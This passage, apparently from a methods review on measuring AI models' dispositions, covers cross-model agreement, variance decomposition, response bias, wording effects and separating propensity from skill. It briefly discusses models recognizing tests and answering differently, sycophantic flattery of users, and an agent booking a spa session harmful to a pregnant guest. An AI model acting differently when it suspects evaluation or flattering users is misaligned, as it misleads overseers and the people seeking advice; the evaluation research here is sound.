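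Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analyzed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This doesn't show that the models learned independently, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the question would look hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any pattern of agreement. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance how much agreement to attribute to the questions, and justify that choice.

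### Agreement when no answer is correct

*Artificial Hivemind* looked at open-ended requests, where models can give many good answers. The researchers collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to 100 requests based on real conversations. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

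As a baseline, the paper gives a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies, which mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is very easy to exceed, since any two descriptions of phone cases will have a lot in common. They compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs scoring above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of replies from a single model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

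Parikh avoids this problem by asking for one word and counting exact matches. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, although any tree would do. In an older survey, only 31% of people named oak first. The most common answer had a larger share among models than among people in 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare, averaging 69% against 36%. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, who listed many examples of each category, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the models' agreement on oak is a shared disposition.

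### Telling facts from shared training

Evaluators can check models' answers to questions with a correct answer against a key, but the key may be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. For six of those questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models choose the same supposedly wrong answer, the question and its key are therefore worth checking by hand.

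Faulty keys probably explain only a small part of the agreement on errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors were strongly correlated. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answer keys, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

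A value dilemma has no answer key, but the evaluator can test why models agree by changing the facts in the prompt. In the subscription example, the business might have two years of cash instead of one month, and the owner might accept advertising. If the models stop recommending fees, the original facts probably determined their answers. If they all still recommend fees, a shared habit is more likely, provided they noticed the change. The evaluator can also increase the cash reserve step by step. One model might stop recommending fees at three months of cash and another at twelve, which would reveal a difference between models that agree at both extremes.

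Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a simple form of this check. They asked models in separate questions whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both may just tend to say yes. After adjusting for this tendency, they found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The check misses consistent misconceptions, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

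Comparing a model before and after post-training can help locate the source of a shared habit. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked a version of Llama 3.1 with no post-training to complete metaphors about time. With a plain prompt, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. The model had evidently learned to associate assistant-like text with the river metaphor in pretraining.

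The researchers then trained the model on about a thousand example replies. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still favored the river. Five to seven copies were enough to make it use the sandwich. Post-training can therefore add a new habit, but in this small experiment strengthening an old one was much easier.

Parikh's results are similar. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% before post-training to 54% after its first stage. But even before post-training, the model gave that answer a higher probability than the other leading answers in 68% of categories, and this figure didn't rise. By contrast, when asked to pick any word, the model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts before post-training, but chose it in 27 of 198 after the first stage.

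Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so an answer fixed by the task may appear only after this stage. A change in the model's answer therefore doesn't prove that the developer added a preference. For the subscription dilemma, the evaluator would first need to check that the version from before post-training can interpret the business's finances.

Comparing models with different origins can show whether agreement extends beyond one group, but choosing models from different companies may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and openly released ones was only 0.07. Gorbett and colleagues used models'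 internal activity to classify claims as true or false, and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors only from 0.36 to 0.26.

A more varied pool of comparison models may include weak ones that disagree only because they misunderstood the question. The evaluator should ask control questions about the facts of each dilemma and discard answers from models that get them wrong.

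To check for test recognition, the evaluator can present the same decision in two long versions, for example inside an email about a company's budget, that differ only in signs of testing, such as labeled options and a request for a single letter. If the models agree less on the version without these signs, they may have been treating the other as a test. Both versions are long because, if only the natural one were, the extra text could distract the models and lower their agreement. The comparison will miss the effect if models still recognize the more natural version as a test.

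### How the pool changes the verdict

Suppose a model takes the profitable option in 80% of dilemmas. Whether this looks unusual depends on which models the evaluator compares it with.

| Comparison pool | Pool average | Difference from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated assistants, each at 40% | 40% | 40 points |
| The same four and four close relatives, each at 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only the four close relatives | 80% | None |

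Adding a model's relatives to the comparison pool makes its trait look shared, even though the model hasn't changed. A pool of unusual models makes an ordinary trait look distinctive. For example, one of the ordinary assistants would look strongly profit-seeking if the evaluator compared it with four models tuned for charity work, which take the profitable option only 10% of the time. Predicting a model's behavior from the cross-model mean has the same problem.

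Including a model's relatives matters less when the comparison pool is large and mixed. Parikh ranked models by how unusual their answers were and found that removing each model's own family from its comparison pool barely changed the ranking. The largest effects were in the GPT family, which had 16 of the 105 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moved from 25th to 17th most unusual.

In a small or uniform pool, shared behavior can disappear from the results. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because their method treats a question that every model misses as hard. The similarities among OpenAI's models became visible once the researchers added models from other developers, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had all missed.

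The right choice of comparison models depends on the claim. A company choosing an assistant needs to compare the ones it could buy. A developer who wants to know what the latest round of training changed should compare the new model with its predecessor, although such a close relative would be a poor choice for most other purposes. For a claim about assistants in general, the evaluator could pick one model at random from each family, repeat the comparison with many sets chosen this way, and report how much the result varies.

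Models from different companies may still be related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both models got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An evaluator can look for such pairs by comparing models' errors on a separate set of factual questions. Removing models because they agree on the value dilemmas themselves would be circular, since it would make the model under test look more unusual than it is.

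The models should also run with comparable settings. Parikh tested 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning could be switched off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. If an evaluator left reasoning on for the model under test but turned it off for the others, the resulting difference in answers could look like a disposition of that model.

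## Splitting score differences into shared, model-wide and item-specific parts

Comparing a model with others can show that it differs from them without showing how. A model that takes the profitable option more often than the rest could have the same average whether it leans slightly toward profit in every dilemma or answers as the others do in most dilemmas but disagrees with them completely about severance pay.

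To tell them apart, an evaluator can use a *crossed design*, in which every model answers every item several times. Each score is then the sum of five parts:

score = grand mean + item effect + model-wide offset + item-specific difference + residual

The *grand mean* is the average of all the scores. An *item effect* is how far the average score on one item is above or below the grand mean. The models share this part, whether because the task fixes the answer or because they have the same disposition. The *model-wide offset* is how far one model's average over all items is above or below the grand mean. The *item-specific difference* is how far the model's usual score on an item is from the sum of the grand mean, the item effect and the offset. The *residual* is how far the score for a single answer is from the model's usual score on that item. When researchers treat the items and the models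 as samples from larger collections, they call this decomposition a *crossed random-effects model*.

### A worked example

Suppose three models rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the profitable option in four dilemmas.

| | Invoice | Late fee | Price rise | Layoff | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
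| Item average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5. Model A averages 6, so its offset is +1. The late-fee dilemma also averages 6, so its item effect is +1. Together these predict that A will rate the late fee at 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. It actually gives 8, which leaves an item-specific difference of +1. The same calculation for every entry gives:

| | Invoice | Late fee | Price rise | Layoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
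| Model A | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Models can give an item the same score and still have item-specific differences on it, as in the price-rise column. All three models gave that dilemma a 4, but A's average is two points higher than C's, so A's 4 is lower than expected from its other answers and C's is higher.

The size of each part is the sum of its squared departures. The item effects are +3, +1, −1 and −3, and each applies to three models, so they contribute 3 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 60. The offsets are +1, 0 and −1, and each applies to four items, so they contribute 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 8. Six item-specific differences of one point contribute 6. The total is 74, of which the item effects account for 81%, the offsets for 11% and the item-specific differences for 8%.

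Most of the variation here is shared. Of the 14 units that do distinguish the models, a ranking by average score uses only 8.

### Why the evaluator needs repeats

If each number in the table is a single rating, the last two parts of the equation cannot be separated, and the item-specific differences may be pure chance.

Repeating each prompt solves this because a model's answers to the same prompt differ only by chance. If each number in the table were instead the average of five ratings whose variance is 2.5, each average would have a chance variance of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which the evaluator could subtract.

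To do that, the evaluator has to convert each sum of squares into a variance by dividing it by the number of values that are free to vary. The four item effects must add up to zero, so only three are free, and their variance is 60 / 3 = 20. The variance is 8 / 2 = 4 for the models and 6 / 6 = 1 for the item-specific differences. Chance accounts for 0.5 of that 1, which leaves an item-specific variance of 0.5. If the variance among the five ratings had been 5, chance would account for the entire 1.

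The other two figures also need correcting. Even if no model had a general leaning, the models' averages over four items would differ because of item-specific differences and chance. These contribute 1 to the models' figure of 4. Because each model answered four items, the remaining 3 is four times the variance of the offsets. That variance is therefore 0.75. Similarly, the variance of the item effects is (20 − 1) / 3 = 6.33. Statisticians call such estimates *variance components*.

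| Part | Share of the sum of squares | Variance component | Share of the variance of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 81% | 6.33 | 63% |
| Model-wide offsets | 11% | 0.75 | 7% |
| Item-specific differences | 8% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Residual | None | 2.5 | 25% |

The sums of squares describe only these twelve averages. The components estimate how much a single rating would vary if the evaluator drew new items and new models from the same collections. Percentages from different studies may therefore describe different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports shares of the uncertainty in a benchmark's average score. On a safety benchmark, variation between repeats was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% of that uncertainty, because averaging over many answers nearly eliminates it.

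Many studies don't repeat their measurements. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as optimism and integrity. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores was common to all the models, and 33.4% came from model-wide offsets. The remaining 32.2% combines item-specific differences with chance, because each model scored each transcript only once per measure.

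They also set the temperature to zero. As Messing points out, this can hide a model's uncertainty, because the software always takes the most probable next piece of text. A model that favors one option by 51% to 49% will give the same answer as one that favors it by 99% to 1%. At ordinary settings, a model's responses to the same prompt can vary considerably. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) took 100 samples from each of 12 models on each of ten prompts, and attributed 10% to 34% of the variance to differences between samples from the same model.

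Evaluators also need to check what a study counts as a repeat effect. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models to repeats, but this figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run of a benchmark. Chance variation in single answers is part of the 26.7% that the analysis leaves unexplained.

More repeats can't make up for having too few models. In a simulation with three models, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimated the variance of the offsets at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three models are enough to illustrate the calculation, but too few to estimate how much language models differ in general.

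### Ten models and 74.9 million word ratings

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) applies the crossed equation to ratings of single words. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on each of 14 scales taken from norms, which are collections of word ratings that psychologists have gathered from people. The models rated, for example, how pleasant, exciting, funny or masculine a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names through taste or touch, and at what age people learn it. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings.

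Averaged over the 14 norms, 32.1% of the variance was shared and 16.9% was item-specific (each item is a word). Offsets and variation between repeats made up the other 51%. The item-specific share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. It was 22.6% for excitement and averaged 14.3% over the five senses.

Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether the equation would detect item-specific differences in data that contained none. For each norm, they simulated 100 datasets with the same amounts of shared variation, offset and noise as they had estimated from the real ratings, but no item-specific differences. When they fitted the full equation to these datasets, the upper bound on the estimated item-specific variance was below 0.033% on every norm, compared with 4.8% or more in the real ratings.

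This *bootstrap null* rules out only chance variation between repeats. The equation removes a model's habit of giving higher numbers to everything, but not a habit of using the ends of the scale. Suppose a model exaggerates every item effect by half. On items with effects of +3, +1, −1 and −3, it will depart from the prediction by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These departures all count as item-specific, although the model ranks the items exactly as the others do. An evaluator can test for this by fitting a separate slope for each model. In the example with three models, different slopes account for 1.2 of the 6 item-specific units.

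A further analysis suggests that there is more to the word ratings than exaggeration. If a model rates "casino" as unexpectedly exciting and funny, it might also rate it as unexpectedly pleasant. For each model, Kriegmair and Wulff used its item-specific differences on 13 norms to predict those on the fourteenth. They then tried to predict the same differences from those of each other model, and divided one result by the other:

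specificity ratio = variance explained by the model's own differences / average variance explained by another model's

The average ratio was above 1 for all ten models, ranging from 1.74 to 3.43. For the original ratings, which still included the shared part and the offsets, the average ratio ranged only from 1.16 to 1.49. If the models differed only in how much they exaggerate, another model's differences would often predict nearly as well as a model's own, because the regression can rescale them.

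The ratios show that a model's departures from the other models are correlated, but not how strongly. Explaining 2% of the variance instead of 1% gives a ratio of 2, and so does explaining 60% instead of 30%. Correlated departures can also reflect a model's ability rather than a disposition, because a model that misunderstands a rare word will depart from the others on several norms at once.

The shares are also hard to compare between norms, because each is a percentage of a different total. Words differ greatly in pleasantness and the models largely agree on those differences, so the item-specific share for pleasantness would be small even if the models differed by as many points as they do on other scales. The 34.0% for gender association may be partly due to a smaller shared part.

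### Whether word ratings bear on conduct

Kriegmair and Wulff argue that a model's ratings of nearly the whole vocabulary reveal how it would judge almost any situation, which seems too strong. Someone may find the word "fee" unpleasant and still advise a struggling business to charge one. A decision depends on how the facts of a case combine, which ratings of isolated words don't measure.

The setup was also unlike ordinary use. Most prompts told the models that they were taking part in a psychology experiment, so they may have given the ratings they expected from a typical participant. The researchers also turned off or limited extended reasoning so that the models would reply with a number immediately. Several norms, such as the age at which people learn a word, have no clear connection to values. Pleasantness is more closely related to values, and the models' item-specific share was smallest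 for that norm.

*RPAM* (2026) proposes a measure of the associations between words in a language model and claims in its title that the measure predicts "downstream outputs". But in one of its downstream tasks, a model rates how pleasant words are, and predicting a rating is a much easier test than predicting a decision.

Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in context and whether they predict behavior. An evaluator could test the link to behavior by checking whether each model's item-specific ratings of words such as "advertising", "layoff" and "discount" predict its choices in dilemmas about those things better than another model's ratings do. Until someone finds such a link, the 16.9% is good evidence that models differ in stable and detailed ways, but only weak evidence that they would act differently.

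### Is an offset a response style or a disposition?

Kriegmair and Wulff call the model-wide offset "bias" and reserve "individuality" for the item-specific part, because they see individuality as how someone responds to particular situations. This definition is too narrow for claims about values. An assistant that affirms users 15 percentage points more often than the others in every kind of conflict has a large offset and no item-specific differences. Its flattery is still a disposition, and it matters to people who ask the assistant for advice.

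An offset can also come from a *response style*, a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of content. One such habit is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect of acquiescence in surveys of people is around 10%.

Kriegmair and Wulff's morality ratings, which had substantial offsets, show why the distinction matters. Each model rated how far it agreed that it related a word to morality, rules or anything else that governed its behavior. A model with high ratings might relate most words to morality, or it might tend to agree with statements in general. The ratings can't separate these two explanations because agreement always counted toward morality.

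Questionnaire designers separate the two by reversing some of the items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that does this. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. From a model's average answers to the two kinds of item, they calculated:

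trait = midpoint of the scale + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) / 2

response bias = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both normal and reversed items gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. A model that answers 4 to the normal items and 2 to the reversed ones gets a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0.

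Respondents with high averages on the normal items will have low averages on the reversed ones if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and high averages on both if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Meyer and colleagues show that bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation between respondents, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation among people and 81% to 90% among models.

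The 56 models included many small ones, and five of them gave the same number to every statement. Leaving out those five lowers the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies that bias accounts for roughly 78% to 87%. The ten commercial models were less biased. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's.

Models can have traits even when response bias accounts for a high share of the differences between their scores. If post-training makes every assistant present itself as calm and agreeable, the models will barely differ in those traits, and even a mild habit of choosing high numbers will account for most of the remaining differences. But the result does undermine taking differences between models' questionnaire scores at face value. Questionnaires with few or no reversed items made models look more consistent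 than they were. Models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on these questionnaires and near zero on balanced ones.

Tests based on choices have the same problem unless the evaluator varies the order of the options. Meyer and colleagues found that models' choices between gambles were at least as prone to response bias as their answers to questionnaires.

Balancing normal and reversed items keeps a model's rating habit out of its offset in the crossed equation, but the habit still appears in the item-specific part. Evaluators usually flip the scores of reversed items so that a high score always means more of the trait. Suppose a model habitually rates every item one point too high. After the flip, its scores are one point too high on normal items and one point too low on reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, these errors cancel in the offset, but the equation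 records an item-specific difference of one point on every item. To remove the habit from both parts, the evaluator has to add a term for how each model responds to the direction of an item.

A response style can be stable. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias had a similar size and direction within one type of test, such as questionnaires, but carried over less well to choices. In that limited sense, the style is also a disposition, and it matters to anyone who uses the model for grading. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, averaging seven models' scores gave a reliable ranking of the transcripts on ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels on only five. An investor who compared one company's score from a strict model with another's from a lenient model could easily rank the companies in the wrong order. But the evaluator should describe a lenient model as a generous rater,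 not as one that cares about integrity.

### Adding wording to the design

Kriegmair and Wulff used one prompt template for each scale, so the template's effect on a model's answers is mixed in with the model's offset and its item-specific differences. To separate that effect, an evaluator has to write several versions of each item and give all of them to every model.

The standard method for planning such a test is *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It asks how well a score from one set of conditions represents the scores from other conditions that the evaluator would accept equally. The evaluator runs a small study to estimate the variance from each source, then uses the estimates to calculate how reliable other designs would be. For a model's item-specific difference on one item, with w wordings and r repeats of each,

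reliability = D / (D + W / w + E / (w × r))

Here D is the variance of the item-specific differences, W is the variance due to changes in those differences with the wording, and E is the residual variance. A reliability of 1 means the measured differences contain no error. Suppose D is 2, W is 3 and E is 5.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, five repeats | 2 / (2 + 3 + 1) | 0.33 |
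| One wording, unlimited repeats | 2 / (2 + 3) | 0.40 |
| Five wordings, one repeat each | 2 / (2 + 0.6 + 1) | 0.56 |
| Sixteen wordings, one repeat each | 2 / (2 + 0.19 + 0.31) | 0.80 |

Using five wordings once each takes as many answers as repeating one wording five times, but it averages out the effects of wording as well as chance variation. In this example, repeating a single wording cannot raise the reliability above 0.40.

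An evaluator who tried only one wording wouldn't notice the problem, because the effect of that wording is the same in every repeat and so looks like part of the model's disposition. The reliability would appear to be (2 + 3) / (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.83. The same problem occurs in Kishore's simulation, where models graded requests written by language learners. Repeats of a single prompt and model agreed at 0.93, but reliability was 0.74 once Kishore allowed for other prompts and models. Kishore wanted to rank the learners' texts and so counted differences between models as error, whereas someone studying the models would count them as signal.

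To measure a model's general leaning, the evaluator should ask more items rather than repeat the same ones. Suppose the offsets have a variance of 1 and the other variances are as above. Asking 20 items once each gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 10 / 20) = 0.67, while asking four items five times each gives 1 / (1 + 6 / 4) = 0.40 from the same number of answers. These figures assume that each item has its own wording. If all the items share a template, adding more of them does not remove the model's general reaction to that template from the offset.

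Wording affects comparisons between models only when the models react to it differently. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. By contrast, Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate classroom transcripts using several kinds of prompt, then analysed the squared gaps between these ratings and the pupils' learning. The choice of prompt alone accounted for about 2% of the variation in those gaps, and particular combinations of model, prompt and transcript accounted for about another 14%.

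### How sensitive value judgments are to wording

The evidence on value judgments is mixed. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from surveys of human values. Their 30 wordings told the model to answer as an average human being, a world citizen or the like, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeats to the standard deviation across wordings, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases variation within the model was larger than the typical difference between models.

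That calculation is deliberately strict. Independent errors partly cancel, so two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to about 0.85 rather than 1.2. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over all 30 wordings would be much more precise. Even so, a single answer to one wording of these questions is often too noisy to show how a model differs from others.

Models' concrete decisions seem to change less with wording than their self-descriptions do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models changed fewer than 9% of their decisions in medical cases after a paraphrase, compared with 3% when the researchers ran the same case again. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected how models described their own values but hardly affected their choices in scenarios. The contrast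 between self-descriptions and decisions is tentative because these studies used different models and rewordings.

Comparing rewordings with plain repeats, as the medical study did, is important because some answers change even when the wording doesn't. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged who was at fault in personal conflicts. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the noise floor of 8.3%. Telling the story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each wording of each question only once, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

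The large effect of point of view also makes it unclear what counts as the same item. If a story told by the other party gives a reader good reason to judge differently, it is a different item, and treating it as a rewording would make a sensible response look like error. Messing gives another example from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Across four wordings of the instructions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

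The evaluator should therefore fix the facts, the options and the answer format before writing the variants, and have someone else check that the question is the same in every variant. In the subscription dilemma, the evaluator can change the sentence order and the name of the business, but not the cash reserve.

### Recognizing a model by its style

Another way to show that models differ is to train a classifier to tell them apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier named the correct source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

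Much of the difference between the models' replies was stylistic. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation from each reply and shuffled its words, a classifier trained on the altered text still identified which model had written it 88.9% of the time. With only formatting left, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%. ChatGPT favored words like "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "based on". Kriegmair and Wulff regard such habits as the machine equivalent of response styles.

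Style in this narrow sense doesn't explain all of the accuracy, which was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the replies and 58.1% after it had summarized each in one paragraph. The content must also differ in some way. Like style, though, this difference could be a general habit that doesn't show what a model favors, such as how much detail it gives. Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's replies as more detailed and Claude's as more concise.

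Classification accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If one model begins every reply with "Certainly" and another never does, a classifier can tell them apart every time, even if their advice is identical. If two models write in exactly the same style, but one recommends the profitable option 60% of the time and the other 40%, the best possible classifier will name the right model from a single reply only 60% of the time, even though that difference could matter to a customer.

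The same caution applies when the classifier is given only questionnaire answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used profiles from the English version of a questionnaire to identify which of nine models had filled in the Chinese version, with an accuracy of up to 0.78, compared with 0.11 for guessing. The models' answers were evidently stable across languages, but much of that stability could come from a consistent preference for high numbers or for declining certain questions. To test whether values contribute, an evaluator could use reversed items to remove each model's response bias and then run the classifier again.

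## Separating what a model tends to do from what it can do

A difference between models can be stable, specific to certain items and unrelated to style, yet still be a difference in skill. Suppose an assistant never uses a payment tool to move money without permission. It may be respecting the account holder's wishes, or it may be unable to work the tool. A model that wrongly answers "no" may not know the answer, or it may say "no" whenever it is unsure. The crossed decomposition can't separate these explanations, because skill, like disposition, varies across models and items.

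*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Researchers often call a disposition a *propensity*. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. For example, it may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but decline to.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested both in agents that operate a computer. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. GPT-6.1-sol, set to reason at length, completed harmful actions like this booking in only 0.2% of runs, but it ran out of steps in 93% of runs on the harmful versions. The study also included a harmless version of every task, in which the water might be 32 °C,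 and the model failed to finish 74.7% of these. Its low rate of harm therefore mostly reflects how rarely it got far enough to complete the action, rather than caution.

### Equal scores from different right answers

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 3,253 items right, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 3,239. Both were right on 2,167 items, both were wrong on 1,436, and exactly one was right on the other 2,158.

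That number isn't surprising in itself, since two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would differ on about 2,830 items. But it means that nearly equal totals leave a lot of room for differences in skill or habit. To look for these, Luo and colleagues extended the ordinary logistic item model:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance + answer effect

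The distance comes from a map on which the fitting procedure places every model and every item. A model does better than its overall level predicts on items near it, and worse on items far away. When the researchers first fitted the map, items from the same task often separated by their correct answer. In a task called Navigation, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. The researchers therefore added the answer effect, which is how much better or worse a model does when a particular answer is correct.

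The clearest leanings appear in the raw results of another yes/no task, Web of Lies. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, so it evidently answered "Yes" every time. Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite results and evidently always answered "No". From their accuracies alone, 49% and 51%, both models would seem to be guessing.

For a task with two possible answers, an evaluator can distinguish skill from leaning by calculating accuracy separately for the "Yes" and "No" items. The average of the two reflects skill and the gap reflects leaning. BgGPT has an average of 50% and a gap of 100 points. A third model, calme, got 111 "Yes" items and 118 "No" items right, for an average of about 92% and a gap of about 1 point. The questions have to be clear, though. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* criticizes an earlier study for adding phrases like "don't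 you agree" to its questions, because a "yes" to such a question can mean either agreement or disagreement.

On yes/no items, the average fitted effect was −0.05 for Phi and −2.24 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek did worse on these items than its overall level would predict. The averages combine items whose correct answer is "Yes" with items whose correct answer is "No", so they don't show whether DeepSeek favors one answer. To test for that preference, an evaluator would have to compare the model's effects on the two kinds of items.

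Removing the answer effects from the scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The second ranking doesn't measure pure skill, because it gives too much weight to one counting task. Each model's effects must add up to zero over 41 possible answers, 17 of which are numbers from that task. The task therefore gets about 41% of the weight in a model's overall level, although it has only 4% of the items. DeepSeek got 61% of the counting items right and Phi 39%, so counting may explain much of DeepSeek's rise. When Luo and colleagues let the effects differ by task, which reduces the weight of counting, DeepSeek ranked 229th and Phi 615th.

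Preventing answer habits is safer than subtracting them afterwards. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues scored the probability of each option's label, such as "A". The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with one based on the text of the options with no labels shown. After they removed the estimated label effects, the correlation fell to 0.88. Neither ranking is necessarily correct, but the adjustment did not reproduce the models' behavior without labels.

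### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

In the ordinary logistic model, a higher level of the measured trait always makes success more likely. That is reasonable for a skill but often wrong for a disposition. Suppose a shop's costs have risen, and its owner asks an AI model to keep the business profitable for years. The AI can leave prices alone, raise them by 5%, or raise them by 30% and drive away regular customers. The 5% increase is the right choice, but an AI with too little concern for profit will leave prices alone, and one with too much will raise them by 30%.

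*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) separates what a model tends to do from what it can do by giving each item an interval of suitable levels of a tendency, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. The width of the interval depends on what is at stake. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

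The probability that a model at level θ succeeds is the product of a rising logistic curve and a falling one:

P = A × S(a′(θ − l)) × S(a′(u − θ))

Here S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The other two quantities depend on half the width of the interval, r = (u − l) / 2:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / S(a′r)²

As in the ordinary model, a is the discrimination. The term a′ makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals, and the factor A raises the peak to exactly 1 at the middle of the interval. Together, a′ and A keep the probability at either limit of the interval close to one half.

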